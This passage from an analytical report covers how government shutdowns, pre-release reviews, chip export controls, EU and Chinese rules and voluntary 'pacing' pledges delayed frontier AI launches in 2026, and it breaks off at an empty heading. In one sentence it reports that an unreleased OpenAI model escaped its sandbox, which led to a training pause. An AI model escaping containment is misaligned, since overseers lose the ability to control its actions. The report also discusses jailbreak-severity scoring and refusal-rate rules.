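After the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch moved the median IPO date into November and raised the low-end valuation to about $720 billion, recovering about three-quarters of the drop. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the shutdown did not prevent a successful listing. But a November IPO was quite likely under either June forecast, so we can't tell from the outcome whether 88% or 78% was the better estimate. The forecasts are also one company's judgement, and Anthropic's shares were not trading on an exchange in June.

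Investors' fears could have cost Anthropic far more than the lost sales. If the shutdown had lowered a $1 trillion valuation by just 1%, the loss would have been $10 billion, about 70 times the estimated $140 million in lost sales. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to settle quickly, even on terms that slowed its future launches.

### OpenAI's delayed launch

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

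OpenAI released the model to those partners the next day. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an "open access launch". Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the general release would follow on Thursday 9 July. The request therefore delayed general access by 13 days. This figure is more reliable than the estimate for GPT-5.2 because Altman stated OpenAI's plan himself, though he had an interest in blaming somebody else for the delay.

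The delay probably cost OpenAI little revenue. Its run-rate revenue was then about $40 billion a year, or $110 million a day. Assuming GPT-5.6 would have raised sales by 5% from the first day, the 13-day delay cost about $70 million. OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview, so it may have used the time to improve the model's safeguards. But it had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses, and it didn't ask for the extra time.

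OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company described the limited release as the "strongest path to broader availability" in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI evidently thought refusing might lead to a longer delay.

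The government's request to OpenAI probably also reduced what the shutdown cost Anthropic. If GPT-5.6 had been open to everyone on 26 June, Fable's former users could have tried it while Anthropic's best available model was Opus 4.8. Instead, Fable came back eight days before GPT-5.6 reached the public.

The general release of GPT-5.6 seems to have changed how Anthropic sold Fable. Anthropic had planned to include Fable in subscriptions only until 7 July and then charge for it separately. In mid-July it announced that its more expensive subscriptions would include Fable from 20 July, for up to half of their usage limits. The programmer Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from GPT-5.6 had made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. Anthropic may also have found more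 chips. But it changed an announced plan within two weeks of a rival's launch, which is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than two launches close together. The pressure affected the price of a model Anthropic had already released rather than how long it tested a model.

### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

When officials approached OpenAI, they were still designing a system for reviewing new models. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable's launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that agencies would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". General customers could wait longer than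 30 days, because the trusted partners would get the model first.

An earlier draft allowed reviews of up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says Trump had reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The difference between 30 and 90 days is large for companies that release models often. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 only 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, so with 90-day reviews it could have had three or four models waiting at once.

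The order expressly says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. In October, however, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. He makes his case most fully in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he argues that several steps together created the system, though no single step did. The government switched off Anthropic's models, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the review framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

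Kessler's testimony supports Conner. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system, and Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. The administration has also started choosing who gets early access to models, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official, however, told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

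The official may be right in a narrow legal sense, because no law requires a developer to ask for permission. But a developer that expects a ban if it doesn't ask is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, without the published standards and way to appeal that a normal licensing system has. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June shutdown the "worst version" of licensing, because it came after the launch and followed no agreed threshold for danger.

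The strength of the threat is uncertain. The closest thing to a test came when Amodei reportedly refused to withdraw Fable and export controls followed. But the controls lasted less than three weeks, and the government may have imposed them because of Amazon's report rather than the refusal. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model and that its action on Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to the secrecy and to one president having so much control over which companies can launch.

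### Do reviews make developers launch sooner, later or in stages?

A developer that fears a shutdown has a reason to wait for a review, but lost sales alone would rarely justify the wait. Under the starting assumptions for Fable, waiting 30 days would cost about $230 million, more than the estimated $140 million in sales lost in the shutdown. Suppose launching without a review carries a one-in-four chance of a shutdown, and a review eliminates that risk. Waiting is then worthwhile if a shutdown would do more than about $930 million of damage in total, or $790 million beyond the lost sales. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a fall of less than 0.1% in its value would account for that $790 million. A company about to sell shares should therefore be unusually willing to cooperate with a review.

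Real reviews don't completely remove the danger of a shutdown, and how much they help depends on which jailbreaks the government objects to. Another month of testing makes little difference if officials might shut down a model over any jailbreak, because somebody will always find one, but it is much more useful if they act only on serious ones. After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability, though it might score higher on ease of discovery because the prompt was simple.

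The GPT-5.6 case shows that government involvement can delay a launch. But OpenAI received the request shortly before its planned launch date, and a company that expects a review can start it earlier. If the government examines a model while the developer is still testing it or waiting for chips, the review may add no delay.

Reviews may also have delayed several launches in August. Officials reportedly finished the framework early that month. The only main launch in August was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then each launched a model between 1 and 3 September, roughly 30 days after the framework was ready. Reviews that all began in early August would produce this pattern. But OpenAI had paused Astra in August for its own reasons, and Google's September model was another Flash, which may not have been powerful enough to need a review. Outsiders can't check whether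 reviews caused the delays, because neither the framework nor a list of reviewed models is public.

There is little sign that developers launched sooner to avoid a review. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order and about two months before the framework was ready, but it probably wasn't trying to escape scrutiny. Anthropic says it had been working with the government on the approach behind the order since April, and officials had helped test Fable's safeguards.

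The best-supported effect is on staged releases. OpenAI turned a planned general release into a restricted one at the government's request. The executive order makes this easier to repeat, because it sets the expectation that developers will give trusted partners access before the public. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, before the order, and developers have other reasons to release models in stages. The restricted stage became shorter after the summer, so the framework does not seem to have made customers wait longer at that stage.

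Developers seem to prefer cooperating with government reviews to fighting them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* predicted that American developers would take part voluntarily, if only to head off stricter rules later. Anthropic went further and asked for reviews to become law, with the same rules for every frontier developer. Such a law would help Anthropic commercially, because a delay hurts a company less when its rivals have to wait too. Anthropic also had reason to fear unequal treatment. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on safety.

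A developer could also avoid a review by not releasing the model at all. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) urged the government to consider models that companies never intend to release, because developers use their most capable models internally first and may keep some there. The 30-day review takes place before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a model that only the developer's own staff use might never be reviewed. If so, a slow or unpredictable review would keep the model from customers while the developer kept using it to build the next one.

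## How chip controls and local rules delay launches outside the United States

The Commerce Department controlled exports of Fable 5 for less than three weeks, but it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chip controls make a model slower to build but don't forbid its launch, so their effect on a release date is harder to see than that of a ban. Local rules in Europe and China can delay a launch after the model is ready, because the developer must satisfy a country's law before offering the model there.

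### From fewer chips to a later launch

Training a model of a given size takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, so

training time = computation needed / (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed put to use)

A developer with half as many chips needs twice as long to train the same model. Switching to an unfamiliar chip can also slow training, because engineers have to rewrite software and failures interrupt the run.

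The time between releases grows by less than the training time, since some of the work doesn't depend on chips. Suppose a company needs F months for that work and T months for work limited by chips. If it loses a proportion x of its compute, the gap between models becomes

F + T / (1 − x)

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If computing power limits the pace of work for all six months, a one-year gap would mean that Moonshot had lost 50% of it. If it limits the pace for only four months, the loss would be 60%, and for only three, 67%. The forecast is therefore believable only if Moonshot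 gets at least half of its computing power abroad. It also assumes that Moonshot would keep building models of the size it now plans, though it could train a smaller one and launch sooner.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips in other countries because they can't import the best ones. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and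 Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies operating there.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the threshold at only about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 300 of the newer B300s. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the end of October, a B300, which is a Blackwell chip, rented for $7.72 an hour, so $150 million would have paid for about 2,200 of them for a year, around seven times the threshold.

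The rule can't yet have lengthened anyone's release schedule by much. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Moonshot's forecast concerns a complete loss of access, and the government could still grant licences or change the rule after public comments close in January.

Overseas chips seem to have mattered to Moonshot's latest major model, Kimi K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Kratsios also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Fable was on sale for only about three days in June, then again from 1 July. K3 came out in mid-July, so Fable's answers could have helped only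 with the last stages of training.

### Delays that chips don't explain

Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and had not done so by the 26th. The model was already behind schedule before the new rule, partly because American developers had become better at protecting their models against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' sources. The same source expected the rule to delay the release further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

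Distillation saves compute because a developer can learn from a stronger model's good answers instead of finding them by trial and error. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. According to The News International, DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models, and that losing distillation entirely could widen the gap to nine months. American companies' efforts to protect their models may therefore be slowing Chinese launches alongside the US government's chip controls, and both tightened in the same few months.

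Zhipu still launched another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a quarter of the roughly 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of two to three trillion parameters. Zhipu delayed its main model but kept launching others, as OpenAI did when it postponed GPT-5. Zhipu's shares trade in Hong Kong, which gives it an extra reason to show investors something new.

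### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek has had the longest well-documented delay. After it released R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May 2025, but it could not complete a training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference, meaning running the finished model for users (TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems*).

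DeepSeek updated its older models in the meantime, but its next flagship was V4, which it released as a preview on 24 April 2026, 459 days after R1. Several things went wrong during that time:

- The switch to Huawei probably led to the failed training run and delayed V4 by months, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). An account linked to Chinese state television also said DeepSeek spent months reworking its software for Ascend, but presented this as a strategic choice (The Edge Singapore's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026)).
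- People inside DeepSeek disagreed about how to train the model. An insider told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made demands that were hard to reconcile with the work.
- Researchers left. TechNode (2026) reported that V4's technical report marked 10 of its nearly 300 authors as having gone. That is a small share, but Chinese media counted at least five core researchers among the departures since mid-2025.
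- Money was short. DeepSeek postponed training a model that could handle images and video because it lacked both compute and cash, and it began looking for outside investors only in April 2026.

Moonshot faced the same American controls as DeepSeek, reportedly used Nvidia chips abroad, and still released a major model about every six months. This suggests that DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei's chips delayed its releases more than the controls did directly. But Chinese officials would have had less reason to push Huawei's chips if DeepSeek could have bought Nvidia's best ones freely.

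The case also suggests that a need for capital can delay a release rather than hurry it. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders demanding a launch, but ChinaTalk argues that it lost staff and its lead over Chinese competitors because it lacked a profitable business. Money from more investors might have paid for chips and researchers and let DeepSeek release V4 sooner. In July 2026 DeepSeek suspended its second round of fundraising after comments widely attributed to Liang went viral (Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

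Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Gordon (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips. ChinaTalk cited an analysis of the model's technical report and concluded that DeepSeek had still used Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post also reported that leading Chinese models depend on American chips for training. ChinaTalk's account is more convincing because DeepSeek had so recently failed with Ascend.

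DeepSeek launched V4 despite a shortage of chips to serve it. It warned that it could handle only limited use of the larger version, V4-Pro, until Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume in the second half of the year. It cited the shortage as the reason for charging up to 12 times as much for Pro as for the smaller Flash version. About a month later, it made a 75% price cut permanent, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. This was before the Huawei systems were due in volume, so the shortage was probably not the only reason for the original price.

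By December DeepSeek was serving substantial traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over a two-hour period, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens and users typically waited 0.28 seconds for the answer to begin. These are good results, though DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97% of the input while handling earlier requests (凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026)). The results show that Huawei's chips can run one of DeepSeek's smaller models well. Training a flagship model is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

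### How much compute Huawei can supply

Huawei's new chips can shorten Chinese release schedules only if the company makes enough of them. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that one of Huawei's largest sites, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

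Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. That is the central estimate, with a range of about 3% to 12%. A training run that took one week on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 weeks at Horinger, even if engineers used both sets of chips equally well.

Computing power is scarce for Chinese developers nationally, not only at Horinger, although two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger. Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If American officials enforce the new rule strictly, Chinese developers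 will probably have to choose between smaller flagship models and later launches.

### Products that reached Europe late

American developers have enough chips to serve Europe but have sometimes launched there months later than at home. The table gives the delay in five cases from 2024 and 2025, counted from the first broad release in the United States.

| Product | United States | European Union | Lag in days | Law the company blamed |
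|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, the version built on Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 20 March 2025 | 336 | Data protection law |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 | None in particular |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 | None in particular |
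| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | 15 September 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 88 | Digital Markets Act |

The median delay is 88 days. These cases show how long a delay can last but not how common delays are. The late products were all consumer applications or features that use personal data or connect closely with a phone. None was a new flagship language model. OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, in Europe and the United States on the same day in August 2025.

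Apple's case is the best evidence that a law delayed a launch. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to open certain features to competitors. In June 2024 Apple said this could force it to weaken its products' privacy and security, so it would hold Apple Intelligence back. The act covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple offered Apple Intelligence on Macs in the EU in October 2024. The software was evidently ready, and the act was the main legal difference between the two devices. The 154-day delay mattered less to many Europeans than its length suggests, because Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish only in the March update.

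European officials disputed that the law required Apple to wait. The Commission said companies were welcome to offer such products if they followed the rules. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said Apple had in effect admitted that the features would restrict competition. Both sides may have been partly right, since complying with the law takes engineering work, but a company that would rather not share its features also has an interest in making the law look burdensome.

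Regulators played a more direct part in Meta's delay. Meta wanted to train its models on public posts by European adults, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to wait. In June 2024 Meta paused the training and said it would not launch its assistant in Europe yet, because without European data it could offer only a "second-rate experience". The commission welcomed the pause but had not banned the assistant. Meta launched it in Europe in March 2025 with a model it had not trained on European users' data. It could apparently have launched such a product months earlier, so part of the 336-day delay was a commercial choice.

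The EU's AI Act accounts for little of these delays, though people often blame it for late launches. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, after four of the five products had reached Europe.

### Registration in China

China requires some developers to register before they launch. Since 15 August 2023, its rules have covered public generative AI services in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must assess the security of these services and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules don't cover research or internal company tools that the public can't use.

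A 2024 technical standard requires the provider to test its model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering risks such as banned political content and discrimination. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions the provider has marked for refusal, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse almost everything.

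The regulator doesn't publish how long applications take. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public 168 days later, on 31 August, but the rules were not yet in force for most of that time. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou as saying that the company had failed the first time without a clear reason and that the process had taken months. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year, so registration had become fairly routine.

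Registration probably delays a company's first public service much more than its later models. Zhipu and MiniMax each launched models in quick succession around their listings, which would be difficult if every version had to wait months for approval. A developer can also publish a model's weights or sell access abroad before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. The requirement has had little effect on Anthropic's or OpenAI's launch timing, because both restrict access in mainland China.

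### What the delays cost

There is no public figure for the revenue that Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek has lost by releasing models late, but DeepSeek's own numbers allow a rough estimate of what a shortage of chips for serving can cost. According to 凤凰网, a fully loaded Ascend card running V4.1 Flash brings in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. If DeepSeek had enough customers to fill another 10,000 cards but could not get the cards for 90 days, it would lose about 2.5 billion yuan (roughly $360 million) in revenue. The loss would probably be smaller because cards are not always fully loaded, although peak prices would raise it.

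Neither Apple nor Meta has said how much its European delay cost. Both products were free, so the companies lost few direct sales. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said in January 2025 that the iPhone 16 had done better in markets that had Apple Intelligence. But in the last quarter of 2024, when EU iPhones lacked it, Apple's revenue rose by 11% in its European region and by 4% in the Americas. The European region also includes India, the Middle East and Africa, so the comparison is rough, but the delay caused no obvious drop in revenue.

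A late launch would cost more for a model that customers pay for. Suppose again that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue of $67 billion a year by 10%, and that the EU accounts for a fifth of its sales. An 81-day lag there, as long as Sora's, would cost

$67 billion × 0.10 × 0.20 × 81/365 ≈ $300 million

The EU's share is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out any European customers who would move to a rival for good.

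## Can one developer slow down without losing?

Chip shortages and local rules force developers to slow down. Developers can also choose to slow down, and by late 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies were saying that the whole industry should. If rivalry determines when developers release models, one that slows down alone loses sales and its lead while the others continue. But it should lose little by waiting a few weeks if release dates depend on readiness, capacity and reputation.

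### What a lone delay can achieve

Suppose the leading developer is three weeks ahead of the next one and waits six weeks before releasing its model. Its rival reaches the same point after three weeks, so the more capable model arrives only three weeks late, and the former leader is now three weeks behind. With a ten-week lead, the model would arrive six weeks late and the leader would still be four weeks ahead. A developer that isn't in the lead can't postpone the next advance by waiting, unless its rivals slow down in response.

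In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the actual gap is no more than a few months between American companies and rarely more than 6 to 12 months between American and Chinese models. An American leader could therefore probably stay in front if it waited a few weeks, but not if it waited a year.

In June 2026, Anthropic's position was that it would pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the case against stopping alone with rough numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds the most powerful systems first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. A delay that cuts Anthropic's chance of being first to 40% lowers the overall chance to 68%. To bring it back to 70%, Anthropic would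 have to use the extra time to raise the chance of a good outcome when it is first from 80% to 85%.

The argument assumes that Anthropic is 20 points safer than its rivals, which is Anthropic's own opinion. A rival could believe the same about itself and also refuse to stop. If the companies were equally safe, losing the lead would do no harm, and any safety work done during the delay would be a gain.

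Rivals may also copy a company that slows down, which is the idea behind Anthropic's "race to the top". For example, Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that being in the lead, where the example is most powerful, also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and encouraging others to join both. He doesn't think the race towards safety justifies the race towards superintelligence, since a company in second place can also set an example.

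### The September call

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments work with the industry to govern the pace, and that the United States seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access whatever its rivals did, but made no such commitment to slow down.

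By that night the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had publicly agreed, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry, had dissented two days earlier. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the shift towards safety to require sacrifices and thought they were worth making.

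OpenAI announced its pilot with embedded assessors two months later, so Anthropic's example seems to have spread. But a company loses little ground to competitors by letting in evaluators, and agreeing on a slower pace is much harder. In October Altman presented to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted a "reality check" on how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

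Critics pointed out that both leading companies kept launching models. Anthropic released three in the two months after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. These launches are weak evidence of insincerity, because Anthropic had nearly finished Opus 5.5 when the essay appeared, and a slowdown in development takes months to affect releases. But they show that supporting a slowdown didn't stop either company from selling what it had already built.

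In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was more concerned about who would be in charge. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its IPO, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that slows every developer equally keeps the leader ahead, so Amodei's proposal served Anthropic's interests as well as addressing his stated fears. But Anthropic's lead was less secure than Karpf suggested, since businesses were already spending more on Astra than on Claude Fable.

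### Three separate measures in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further on its own. The essay describes three measures that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What Anthropic stops | What it can still do | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining its next model | Research, further training and sales of existing models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
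| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Train them and use them internally | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable | Use it for other work, such as safety research | 14 days after training each such model, as an experiment |

Press reports treated the six-week period and the release pause as the same thing. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but Amodei set no end date for the release pause. He could lift it before January or keep it much longer.

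The release pause affects launch dates most directly. Amodei wrote that it meant "pushing back some model launches" because the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 despite its crude classifiers, but this time it chose to wait, which fits the view that readiness determines launch dates. Amodei did not name the models or their planned dates, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic gave up two weeks of sales or several months. Fable 5.2 went on sale three weeks before the essay, so the pause either began after that launch or did not apply to it.

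Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers could slow the company for longer than the six weeks.

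Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was just a natural gap between two training runs. Anthropic might have used those weeks and chips to train existing models further anyway. The transfers make this less likely to be the whole explanation, and a false claim would be risky because so many employees could expose it. A record of when Anthropic originally reserved chips for the run would be better evidence.

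### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group used its quantitative model of AI progress to compare forecasts with and without the delay. The model's results vary widely because its inputs are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the median estimate is slightly too low.

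The setback is only two to three days because Anthropic delayed one pretraining run without stopping its research. Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better training methods and improving existing models, and the delayed run can then use what they have learned. Two to three days is 5% to 7% of the 42-day delay, as if more than nine-tenths of normal progress had continued.

The forecasts for the waiting periods are larger, partly because the group assumed developers would keep applying the waiting periods as AI took over more of the research.

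| Waiting period before a new model can help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to start with 60 to 90 days. Lifland assumed that the longer version would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so the first row may also overstate its effect.

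In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait, comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but they would delay progress by less than that, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given.

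These estimates support both sides of the argument about lone delays. If the training delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, Anthropic gives up little by delaying, but the delay also does little to postpone the danger. The financial cost looks bearable. Under the assumptions that put the cost of a four-week delay at $0.5 billion, selling the next model six weeks late would cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion, or 1% of what it had just raised in its IPO. A company that still needed investors' money might find the same delay much harder to afford.

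The two or three days also don't include the gains in security and alignment that Amodei wanted from the delay. If six weeks of work prevented a theft of the model's weights, that would matter far more than a slightly later arrival date. Lifland's broader objection is that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years, so even a much longer American delay would be too short without an agreement that includes China.

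### How OpenAI and investors responded

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that "competition drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. The proposed limits and standards are for the whole industry, so they require little of OpenAI until others agree.

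OpenAI had already slowed down without waiting for its rivals. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an OpenAI training delay in September with a similar cause, which may be the same pause or a continuation of it. Anthropic, by contrast, said no incident had prompted its delay.

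OpenAI's experience is a slightly longer test than Anthropic's, and the results are mixed. OpenAI launched Astra soon after the August pause and won business from Anthropic, so the pause did no obvious damage at first. But OpenAI had already trained Astra. The later withdrawal of GPT-6.1 and competition from Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 may each have slowed OpenAI's growth in October and November, when its revenue was flat.

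Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's announcement, even though a delay could reduce its sales. Nolan put the rise at roughly 7% when the market opened. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85.

The 8% rise to $98.85 doesn't show that investors rewarded Anthropic for caution. It implies that the shares had closed at about $91.50 the previous trading day. They had fallen below $83 the week before, so they had already gained more than 10% within days. Investors might also have bought shares because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company did not confirm the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. The training delay wasn't entirely new, since an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned it to Axios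 six days earlier.

A few days is too soon to see how customers will react, because they can't yet notice the lack of a model that Anthropic hasn't started to pretrain. It is also too soon for rivals to have done much. Better evidence will be whether another company launches a clearly better model before Anthropic's next one in 2027, and whether the customers who leave come back.

### Models that stay inside the company

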